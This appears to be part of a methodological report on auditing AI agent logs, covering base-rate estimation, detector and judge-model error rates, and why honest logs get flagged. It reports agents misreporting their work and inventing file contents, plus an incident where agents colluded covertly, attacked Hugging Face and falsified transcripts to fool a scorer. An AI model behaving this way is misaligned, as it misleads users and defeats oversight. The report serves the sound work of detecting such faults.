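A benchmark's design determines how often agents have a reason or opportunity to misreport, so rates from ordinary use are more relevant to a company's audit. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and kept 16,118 episodes after a second check. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58 percent of these. Typically, the agent claimed that a feature, test or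 deployment worked, and the developer replied that it didn't.

The 22.58 percent figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which would cover 17.7 percent of sessions if each occurred in a different one. Because one session can contain several episodes, the share of sessions with a recorded episode is probably lower. But the count leaves out misstatements that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment, so the share of sessions with any false report could be higher than 17.7 percent.

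Shares of complaints are also a poor basis for comparison, because the overall rate of complaints varies. Developers raised complaints of all kinds more than twice as often per message in code editor sessions as in command-line sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a smaller share of episodes in editors (20.4 percent) than on the command line (26.7 percent), but multiplying each share by the overall complaint rate gives roughly 27 complaints about false reports per 1,000 user messages in editors and 14 on the command line. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

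Users also notice some failures more easily than others. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected failure reports from Reddit and asked 73 experienced users about specific failures. They concluded that neither Reddit posts nor users' unprompted memories reliably show how common a failure is. The participants also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. A count of complaints may therefore miss a larger share of serious misstatements than of trivial ones.

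*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoided this problem by having a judge model read each session, whether or not the user had complained. The study covered 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and the researchers' own internal work. The judge looked for "overselling", which means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions. A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production, or if it was flagrant, like the sixteen invented answers. The 1.8 percent excludes milder cases. For instance, one agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which the judge's instructions class as overselling but not as severe.

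This figure is closer than the others to a base rate per log in ordinary use, but it comes from an imperfect detector. The researchers had a second model argue against every severe verdict and overturn the weak ones. This removes false flags but cannot recover severe cases that the first model missed.

### Deliberate falsification and altered logs

None of these rates separates falsifications from honest mistakes. Overselling can be classed as "flagrant" even without evidence that the agent knew its claim was false.

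Treating every unsupported statement as an invention can be misleading. An earlier benchmark had nine AI research agents each write papers on fifteen open research problems, and its judge model passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of those papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. An agent could pick the wrong run by mistake or because its result looks better, so this finding doesn't establish intent. The pass rate also depended on the judge model. When the researchers had a second model grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many of them as the first.

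Some researchers create conditions in which deception is easy to recognize. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gives agents 200 tasks in restricted environments, for example with a download tool that doesn't work. In its main illustration, an agent makes up the contents of the file it could not download, saves them locally and reports success. Inventing a whole file looks more deliberate than writing one wrong sentence, but these tasks show only how often agents do such things when their tools have failed. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) raise a similar concern that tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, may produce behavior that does not occur in real use.

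The clearest evidence that agents alter their own records comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to exchange messages and looked together for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show something other than what they had run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 percent. The falsification was deliberate, since the agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to fool the scorer.

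The 7 percent comes only from transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and many of those agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so it is not a base rate for agent logs. If no other agent falsified anything, the share among all the agents OpenAI started would be below 0.5 percent. The count of 96 is too low, because METR searched the transcripts with a language model and later found cases the model had missed. All the falsified calls METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out larger, better hidden ones.

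Lists of incidents do not give a rate either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, most of them from before the July incident. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively erased evidence from its logs. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and took 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models. A company that describes more incidents in detail therefore contributes more to the list, and nobody knows how many runs the 44 cases came from.

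METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the work or appear to have finished it, but gives no frequency. Developers also check their own models for false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's recent system cards score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehavior found in coding work. An agent can make either kind of false claim without altering a log or meaning to mislead.

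This evidence does not give a per-log rate of deliberate falsification in ordinary use, so the 0.1 percent in the example of the company with 100,000 logs a week is still an assumption. An auditor looking for falsification should calculate precision for a range of base rates.

### Estimating the base rate from imperfect flags

A company can estimate the base rate from the share of logs its detector flags, if it knows the detector's error rates. The share includes false flags and leaves out missed faults, and the error rates let the company correct for both. This method is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

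Let *a* be the share of all logs that the detector flags. With *b*, *d* and *f* as before, it is the sum of the true and the false flags:

*a* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Solving for *b* gives the correction:

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The company's detector flagged 1,089 of 100,000 logs, so *a* is 1.089 percent. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But the company knows the false-alarm rate only from tests, and a small error in that rate would change the answer a lot.

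| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated base rate | Estimated faulty logs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% | 212 |
| 1.0% | 0.10% | 100 |
| 1.1% | −0.01% | −12 |

A change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate adds or removes about 100 expected false flags, and there are only 100 faulty logs. The detection rate matters much less here. If the company assumed 80 percent instead of 90, it would estimate 113 faulty logs. A negative estimate means that the detector raised fewer flags than the assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce, but it doesn't show that the logs are free of faults.

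To measure a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 38,000 logs it knows are sound. Even if it knew both error rates exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance from week to week. If 100 logs were faulty every week, its estimate of that number would usually fall between about 30 and 170.

The correction works much better for common faults. At the retail base rate of 10.4 percent, a detector with 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms flags about 12.8 percent of runs. If the auditor wrongly assumed a false-alarm rate of 4 or 6 percent, the estimated base rate would be 11.6 or 9.2 percent, still close to the true value. At the telecom base rate, assuming 4 percent would give an estimate of 1.7 percent, more than four times the true value, and assuming 6 percent would give a negative number.

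The same arithmetic applies to published rates. Suppose the judge that found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions detects 80 percent of such cases. The true rate is 2.25 percent if the judge never raises a false flag, but about 1 percent if 1 percent of the other sessions are still wrongly flagged after the second model's check. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show how much a figure near 2 percent depends on the detector's accuracy.

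### Why reviewing only flagged logs biases the estimate

If reviewers examine every flag and judge each one correctly, the company knows how many are false. In the running example they confirm 90 of the 1,089 flags, so the detector's precision is 8.3 percent. Reporting that figure as the base rate would overstate the true rate of faults by a factor of 83. Dividing the 90 confirmed cases by all 100,000 logs gives 0.09 percent, slightly below the true rate of 0.1 percent because the detector missed ten faulty logs.

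The company could correct for this by dividing by the detection rate, since 90 / 0.9 is 100. But it cannot learn that rate from flagged logs, because its reviewers know about only the faults the detector caught, which makes the rate appear to be 100%. A detection rate measured on a test set helps only if the test set contains the same kinds of fault as the real logs.

Suppose another 300 logs leave out a failed step and the detector never flags this kind of omission. The reviewers would still confirm 90 cases and the company would still estimate 100 faulty logs, when there are 400. The detector would actually be catching 22.5 percent of them. If the company then trained the detector on the confirmed cases, it would be using only faults that the detector already finds. To find the others, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged logs.

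## How detectors find omissions and false entries, and how often they err

A detector can find only faults that leave a trace in its input. A list of events may show that an expected step is missing, but not whether the agent's closing message is true. Checking the message requires its text and some evidence of what the agent did. Existing detectors use event sequences or word counts, except for judge models, which use the text of the log.

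### Missing events

An agent that processes orders for an online shop usually goes through the same phases: startup, validation, routing and confirmation. If a log contains events from validation and confirmation but none from routing, some events are probably missing. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, use this regularity to detect missing events in a system of five agents.

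Pathak and Jain's detector uses only the order in which types of event occur, not what the agents write. It relies on a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each agent moves through phases that the log does not record directly. The model consists of the probabilities of moving from each phase to another and the probabilities of each type of event occurring in each phase. Pathak and Jain estimated these from 8,000 normal runs with about 40,000 events, which took 12 hours to collect. They used the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts with a guess at the probabilities, calculates which phases probably produced the events, re-estimates the probabilities, and repeats the last two steps.

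For a new log, the detector calculates the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce exactly this sequence of events. It uses the forward algorithm, which adds up the probabilities of all the paths through the phases that could have produced the sequence. Suppose, for simplicity, that each phase produces exactly one event. If the agent goes from validation to routing with probability 0.98 and from routing to confirmation with the same probability, these two steps together contribute a factor of about 0.96 to the likelihood of a complete log. If the agent goes straight from validation to confirmation with probability 0.005, a log without the routing event is about 190 times less likely.

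Pathak and Jain's detector raises an alarm for any log whose likelihood falls below the 5th percentile of likelihoods in the training data. It found 92.3 percent of omissions. A simpler detector that only counted events had found 71 percent, because many agents legitimately produce events in bursts.

The threshold is set so that 5 percent of the normal training runs fall below it, so the detector should raise false alarms on about 5 percent of new normal runs if they resemble the training runs. Pathak and Jain do not report a measured false-alarm rate for the omission detector. Their 0.9 percent figure is for the whole system, which also enforces rules on data protection and access, and it counts legitimate operations that the system wrongly acted on. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the company with 100,000 logs a week, 100 of them faulty, would get 4,995 false flags and 92 true ones, a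 precision of 1.8 percent.

The company could lower the likelihood threshold so that only 0.1 percent of normal runs fall below it. But the detector would then miss more omissions, and the threshold's position would be uncertain because only eight of the 8,000 training runs would lie below it.

The true false-alarm rate could also be higher than 5 percent. Pathak and Jain attribute most of the missed omissions to retries and fallbacks that did not occur in training. This is surprising, because an unfamiliar sequence should have a low likelihood and raise an alarm, so unfamiliar retries seem more likely to cause false alarms than misses. Each additional event also multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long logs score lower than short ones even when complete, while an omission shortens a log. A detector can compensate by comparing logs of similar length, but Pathak and Jain mention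 no such correction.

A model of this kind also learns any bad practices recorded in its training data. If agents routinely skipped a check during those 12 hours, a log without the check would look normal.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows that statistical monitors, which here use measurements of each step an agent takes, can perform badly outside the conditions they were calibrated for. In a test on 30 runs at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the monitors caught one of three invented counts and raised false alarms on 36 percent of healthy runs. Seven other agents had stopped early without any error. The telemetry did not reveal this, but a five-line check for completion caught all seven.

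### False claims of success

Advani trained classifiers to recognize false successes, the failed runs in which an agent tells the customer that the job is done. For the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, the main input is the agent's closing message. A program counts each word and each pair of adjacent words, and gives more weight to terms that occur in few runs, a method called TF-IDF. The simplest classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each weighted count by a coefficient learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A second classifier, XGBoost, uses the same counts but combines 300 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

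Both classifiers learn which wording tends to accompany false success, without checking whether a refund exists, so their performance depends on how closely new runs resemble the training runs. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random false success scores higher than a random true success.

| New in the test data | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
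| The agent's model | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The domain (airline or retail) | 0.70 | 0.67 |

When Advani added 100 labeled examples of each class from the new domain, logistic regression improved to 0.83 but XGBoost fell to 0.54. A company that starts using agents for a new kind of work would therefore need to label some of its own logs first, and more training data will not help every classifier.

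These scores could be inflated, because Advani's labels for false success come from a phrase search of the same closing message that the classifiers read. A classifier could learn the phrases, which true successes did not have to contain. Advani tested this by training a classifier on everything except the closing message. Its AUROC was 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone, so a classifier can also distinguish false successes from true ones using the rest of the run.

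For AppWorld, the benchmark with simulated email, payment and shopping apps, the classifiers use the sequence of calls the agent made. A run that repeatedly fetches payment records without changing anything is more likely to be a false success, while repeated attempts to place an order suggest an honest failure. On new tasks, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.95.

### Judge models and confident wording

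Advani also gave runs to five judge models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each was prompted for a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score. On tau2-bench, the highest AUROC for any judge under any prompt was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, compared with 0.83 for XGBoost on new tasks. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information about the task does not explain the errors.

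The AppWorld comparison is much less informative, although the gap is larger, with an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge. The test set contained only false successes and honest failures. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer is no for both groups, so a perfect judge would score them equally and get an AUROC of 0.5. An auditor could separate the two groups without the classifier, because the agents had recorded "success" in every false success and "fail" in every honest failure.

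Advani argues that the judges err because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. On tau2-bench, the judges consistently rated false successes as more likely to be complete than honest failures, although every run in both groups had failed. Advani then had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to report success confidently, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

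Confident wording is only part of the explanation. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 but barely changed Llama's and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. In a randomized test on coding agents, Li (2026, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*) showed three judges the agent's final message in some cases and withheld it in others. The message had no detectable effect on how often any of the judges accepted failed work. These judges could inspect the code change itself, so a confident message may have influenced them less.

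A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a log may not fully capture an agent's effects on files or program state, and a judge that can only read the log cannot observe those effects. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their judge the list of unread files, so it only had to classify what the agent claimed.

### Newer judges and other faults

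Advani's judges all date from 2025 or earlier and had to recognize only one kind of fault. Li instead had three judges assess the code changes that 35 coding agents made for 250 programming tasks. Automated tests determined which changes worked. The judges accepted some failed changes as successes, which an auditor looking for failed work would count as misses.

The judges accepted more failed changes from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. A company that measures its judge's error rates on one version of an agent therefore cannot assume those rates hold for the next. When Li applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to a new version using the judge's error rates on the old one, the average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

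*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Mohammadi wrote a script that handles customer-service requests correctly, then inserted one fault into each of several copies of its runs. Some faults, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not detect them. The judge, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the corresponding fault-free runs exactly as often. Overall, it raised false alarms on 33 of 100 fault-free runs.

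The same model did much better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all the faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 sound runs. But it was poor at finding false statements in the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented sentences, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, to each of 50 replies. The model flagged all eight replies containing one particular sentence, but only one of the 42 containing one of the other three. Another judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a detection rate of 99 percent but also flagged all 100 sound runs, so its flags were no use for telling faulty runs from sound ones.

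A more capable judge can reduce false alarms without finding more faults. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an agent match orders with delivery records. The agent could raise its score by marking an order complete without matching it (a false entry) or by removing the order from the list. It tried one of these methods in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. Given the same input and prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 13 of the 14 attempts and 20 of the 35 honest failures, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 6 attempts and 1 honest failure. With a different prompt, Llama raised no false alarms but caught only 4 attempts.

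With the second prompt, Gemini caught nine attempts and still raised one false alarm. Kezendirane then tested both judges on a method the prompt did not name, in which the agent added unrelated orders to the list and completed those. Gemini usually described this behavior correctly but flagged none of the 25 runs.

Omissions from a report are difficult to judge because almost every report leaves something out. Sun, Yan and colleagues tested whether judges could recognize logs containing a decision that the agent should have pointed out to the user (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026). One of their three test sets uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat and treats users' later objections as evidence that a decision mattered. On this set, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the sessions that contained such a decision and 88 percent of those that did not. Across all three sets, three judges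 and two ways of presenting the log, false-alarm rates ranged from 12 to 88 percent.

### What a ROC curve shows

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate (vertical axis) against its false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) at every possible score threshold. At the highest threshold the detector flags nothing, so both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rise, until the detector flags everything and both are 100 percent. Random scores give a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect detector reaches 100 percent detection before its first false alarm, so the area under its curve is 1.

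The AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. Most of these false-alarm rates are too high to be useful in an audit of rare faults. Rates below 1 percent take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently in practice. Suppose one scores 60 percent of faulty logs higher than any sound log and scores the other 40 percent at random. Another ranks every faulty log above 80 percent of the sound logs but below the other 20 percent. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. In the company's weekly logs, the first detector could find 60 of the 100 faulty logs without any false flags, while the second would raise 19,980 false flags before finding one faulty log.

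An evaluation is more useful when it gives the detection rate and the share of correct flags at a stated threshold. Raghav did this for a detector that looks for the moment an agent leaks information. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless calls, the detector caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct.

Advani also reports that XGBoost found 51 percent of false successes when it flagged the top 5 percent of runs, and that 72 percent of its flags were correct. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 percent. With the same detection and false-alarm rates at the company's base rate of 0.1 percent, only about 3 percent of flags would be correct. The company needs false-alarm rates below 0.1 percent, and an AUROC of 0.83 does not indicate how many faults the classifier would still find at those rates.

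### Balanced test sets

Researchers often test detectors on sets with about as many faulty logs as sound ones, because they can then estimate both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate reasonably well from few logs. Precision on such a set is the detection rate divided by the sum of the detection and false-alarm rates, so even a detector that flags logs at random has a precision of about 50 percent.

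In the test based on SWE-chat, Sun and colleagues used 50 sessions with an undisclosed decision and 50 without. The next table gives the precision calculated for their test set and for a base rate of 2 percent. "Organized" means that a program had first grouped the log's messages and tool calls by task.

| Judge and input | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% base rate | Precision at 2% base rate |
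|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw log | 90% | 88% | 51% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, organized | 94% | 84% | 53% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3, raw log | 50% | 40% | 56% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3, organized | 58% | 30% | 66% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.3, raw log | 46% | 36% | 56% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5.3, organized | 54% | 16% | 77% | 6.4% |

The best combination's flags are correct about three times in four on the balanced set, but would be correct only about one time in sixteen if 2 percent of sessions contained an undisclosed decision. The 2 percent is only an example, and the real share may be higher.

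Different class balances also distort Advani's comparison between the classifier and the judge, since the published figures imply that the two were tested on different mixes of runs. When each flagged 10 percent of runs, XGBoost found 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. Advani uses comparisons like this to say that the classifiers find four to eight times as many.

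If XGBoost flags 10 percent of runs and half its flags are correct, it correctly flags 5 percent of all runs. Since these are 72 percent of the false successes, false successes make up about 7 percent of the runs. The same calculation for the judge, whose precision was 58 percent, gives a base rate of about 45 percent. At that base rate, even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of runs could find at most 22 percent of the false successes.

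On a set with 7 percent false successes, the judge would find about 16 percent of them at the same flag rate. The classifier would still find four to five times as many, so its advantage is real. Correcting for the base rate affects precision more. The judge's precision of 58 percent is higher than the classifier's 50 percent, but it would fall to about 11 percent at the classifier's base rate.

### How many sound logs a test needs

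If a detector's false-alarm rate is *f*, the probability that it raises no false alarms on *n* independent sound logs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. An auditor who observes no false alarms can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5 percent. For large *n*, the highest rate the auditor cannot reject is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

The table applies the rule to the company's logs, assuming a detection rate of 90 percent.

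| Sound logs tested, no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False flags a week at that rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,997 | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 sound logs, that is not quite enough to show that half its flags will be correct. A single false alarm would raise the upper limit on its false-alarm rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent.

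Published tests are far smaller. Kezendirane tested detectors on 35 honest failures, and Gemini's one false alarm among them is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1 to 15 percent. In Mohammadi's test, the step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs. Mohammadi calculates an upper limit of 3.6 percent for the false-alarm rate, using a slightly stricter method than the rule of three. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, the judge's precision could therefore be between 55 and 100 percent. At the company's base rate, it could be as low as about 2 percent.

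The rule of three also assumes that the test logs resemble the logs in the audit. Mohammadi's 100 sound runs came from a script that follows the same procedure every time. When Qwen2.5 handled the requests itself, the step-checking judge flagged 4 of the 47 runs that a rule-based checker had passed, or 8.5 percent. The checker cannot detect every type of fault, so some of these flags may have been correct, but in all four cases the agent had only repeated a call. More scripted runs would narrow the statistical uncertainty but would not show how the judge handles repeated calls.

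A test needs fewer faulty logs than sound ones, because precision depends much less on the detection rate than on the false alarm rate. A company that can label only a limited number of logs should therefore spend most of its effort confirming that sound logs are sound.

### From several verdicts to one flag

Some systems have a judge assess individual actions and then need a rule for when to flag the whole log. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used fixed rules to select the actions worth checking, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify them as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flagged a run if Claude classified any action as malicious or three actions as suspicious.

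The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which agents may do something harmful, so the study measures harmful actions rather than false reports. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which the benchmark's automated check and its judge model agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest cases to classify.

On the test set of 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, the system detected 72.8 percent of the unsafe runs and flagged 4 of the safe ones (5.9 percent). On a separate validation set of 41 unsafe and 33 safe runs, it detected 78 percent of the unsafe runs and flagged 8 of the safe ones (24.2 percent). The false-alarm rate was about four times as high on the validation set, but both rates are based on a small number of safe runs.

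Logs with harmful content sometimes triggered a refusal from Sonnet 5.5's safety filters, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. On the test set, 14 of the 59 detections depended entirely on refusals rather than on a verdict. A company looking for false entries in otherwise harmless logs could not rely on refusals to find them.

The rule about three suspicious verdicts accounts for much of the difference in false alarms. On the test set, it added eight detections and one false alarm, flagging an extra 10 percent of unsafe runs and 1.5 percent of safe runs. On the validation set, it added two detections and five false alarms, or an extra 5 percent of unsafe runs and 15 percent of safe runs. A validation run flagged only because of this rule was more likely to be safe than one picked at random from that set.

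These differences become much larger when faults are rare. If the company added the rule to its audit and the rule performed as it did on the test set, the audit would find about ten more faulty logs a week and raise about 1,470 more false flags. At the validation-set rates, it would find about five more faulty logs a week and raise about 15,100 more false flags. Both estimates are rough because they rest on a handful of runs, but even at the test-set rates, the rule would add about 150 false flags for each additional faulty log it found.

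A fixed limit of three suspicious verdicts also makes false alarms more likely on long logs than on short ones. Suppose the judge calls 2 percent of harmless actions suspicious, and its errors are independent. A sound run then has about a 0.04 percent chance of collecting three suspicious verdicts if eight actions are checked, and a 32 percent chance if 100 are. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Zhang and colleagues found that some safe runs in the validation set repeatedly received suspicious verdicts, so three verdicts on one log may all come from the same misunderstanding.

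## Why honest logs get flagged

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each session and record, with supporting quotations, every episode in which a developer corrected a coding agent. The prompt told the model to record only what it could observe directly. The researchers then read 100 of the records by hand and still found false alarms caused by recurring mistakes. They described these mistakes in a second prompt and had GPT-5.4 check all 29,896 records against it. This second pass kept 16,118 records (53.9 percent) and rejected 13,778.

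Two experts reviewed 200 of the kept records and judged 93 percent of them genuine, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 89 to 96 percent. If every rejected record was a false alarm, about half of the original records were correct. The real share may be higher, because the second pass rejected any record whose quotations did not support its claim, even though some of those claims may be true.

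| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected records | Share of all extracted records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may have acted outside the log | 35.68% | 16.4% |
| Alleged misreading of the developer's intent, but no correction | 19.60% | 9.0% |
| Unrequested action, but no objection | 14.97% | 6.9% |
| Session ended before the agent could finish | 12.96% | 6.0% |
| Claim depends on project facts not in the evidence | 8.70% | 4.0% |
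| Criticism of the agent's working style, but no objection | 4.25% | 2.0% |
| Quotations contradict the claim | 3.46% | 1.6% |
| Text cut by the researchers' software, blamed on the agent or developer | 0.38% | 0.2% |

### Evidence outside the log

This invented excerpt shows the most common problem:

```
10:41:02  message      "I'll change the timeout in config.yaml."
10:41:40  message      "Done. The timeout is now 60 seconds."
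10:42:15  session_end
```

If an agent writes "Done" but the log contains no file edit, a detector could reasonably flag the message as false. But many coding tools display edits and commands outside the chat, and an exported chat may leave them out. The missing edit is evidence against the agent only if the auditor knows that this kind of log records every edit.

About 4,900 of the rejected records had this problem. The second pass did not establish that the agents had done the work, so some of these records may describe real false reports. An auditor should count them as unresolved, not as confirmed false alarms. The same applies to most of the roughly 1,800 records from sessions that ended early. If a log stops just after the agent says it will run the tests, the developer may have closed the window.

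Evidence can also be in a different log. Coding tools store subagents' activity in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues collected the subagents' records and merged them with the main log before measuring which files an agent had read. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work in 61 of its 100 runs. An auditor with only the main log could accuse such an agent of falsely claiming to have read files that its subagents had read.

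Sometimes the auditor's own software removes the evidence. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined a program that turns recorded runs into text for a judge model. The program copied the agents' messages but left out every tool call. Agents often call a tool without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps under review looked blank, and checksums did not reveal the problem.

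Xia and colleagues had five models judge the steps with and without the tool calls. According to the benchmark's labels, 30 of the 60 steps were correct. The table shows how many of these 30 each model flagged as errors in two separate attempts, when the text ended at the step being judged.

| Judge | Tool calls missing | Tool calls restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17 | 7 |
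| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 2 |

All five judges had the option to answer that they could not decide. Opus 5 did so at least once for every blank step. Luna flagged 22 of the 27 correct blank steps and 20 of the 26 wrong ones, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. Restoring the calls reduced false flags for three of the five judges, but each of those three still flagged 7 to 9 of the 30 correct steps.

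Giving a judge more evidence does not always make it more accurate. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that saw only the transcripts raised no false alarms on 50 clean cases. When the researchers also gave it the complete server logs, it raised two, and it still missed the same 12 of 27 safety violations. The two false alarms could be chance, but the judge clearly did not make good use of the logs.

### The auditor's own expectations

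In the next invented excerpt, the developer had asked only for a fix to the parser:

```
15:03:20  edit_file   src/parser.py
15:03:58  edit_file   tests/test_parser.py
15:04:30  message     "Fixed the parser and added a test for it."
```

In the next message, the developer asks for a changelog entry and does not mention the test. A judge model may still flag the second edit by applying a norm that agents should ask before adding files. Tang and colleagues call this "normative prior bias". The three categories in which the developer never objected or corrected the agent make up 38.8 percent of the rejections, or about 5,350 records.

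Tang and colleagues were studying visible disagreements, so they counted a flagged record as a false alarm if the developer hadn't objected. But developers overlook some false reports, and flagging one of those would be correct in an audit for false entries.

Expectations matter most when the judge cannot check the facts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* argues that a judge without the decisive evidence must rely on what it already believes, and may penalize a valid approach it does not know. Statistical detectors can similarly flag legitimate but unfamiliar sequences of events. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves. The judges in that study graded answers to test questions, but a judge that audits logs may likewise mistake correct work for errors if it is weaker than the agent.

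### Detectors that ask a narrower question

A detector's label often suggests more than its rule actually checks. Here is an invented log of a data analysis:

```
09:12:05  write_note  "Plan: report a significant effect if p < 0.05."
09:20:44  run_test    p = 0.31
09:21:10  message     "The groups do not differ significantly."
```

A rule that looks for the words "significant effect" in a run with a high p-value would flag a log for overclaiming even if the agent had correctly reported "no significant effect." *CogEEGAgent* (2026) documents similar false alarms in an agent that analyzes recordings of brain activity. Across 3,100 runs, an automated check raised four overclaim flags. All four were unfounded, and three came from plans that the check treated as results. In another small audit, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a blind human review rejected all 31 of an automated checker's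 findings.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, studied a less obvious mismatch. They gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15 percent of the time, often off by only 1 or 2. They did not warn the agents. An invented log of such a run might look like this:

```
11:30:02  calculator  17 * 24 = 406
11:30:09  message     "17 units at $24 each cost $408."
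```

The agent's message contradicts the calculator's result, and the agent never repeated the calculation. A detector that compares reports with tool results would flag the message as false, but the agent's answer of 408 is correct and the calculator was wrong.

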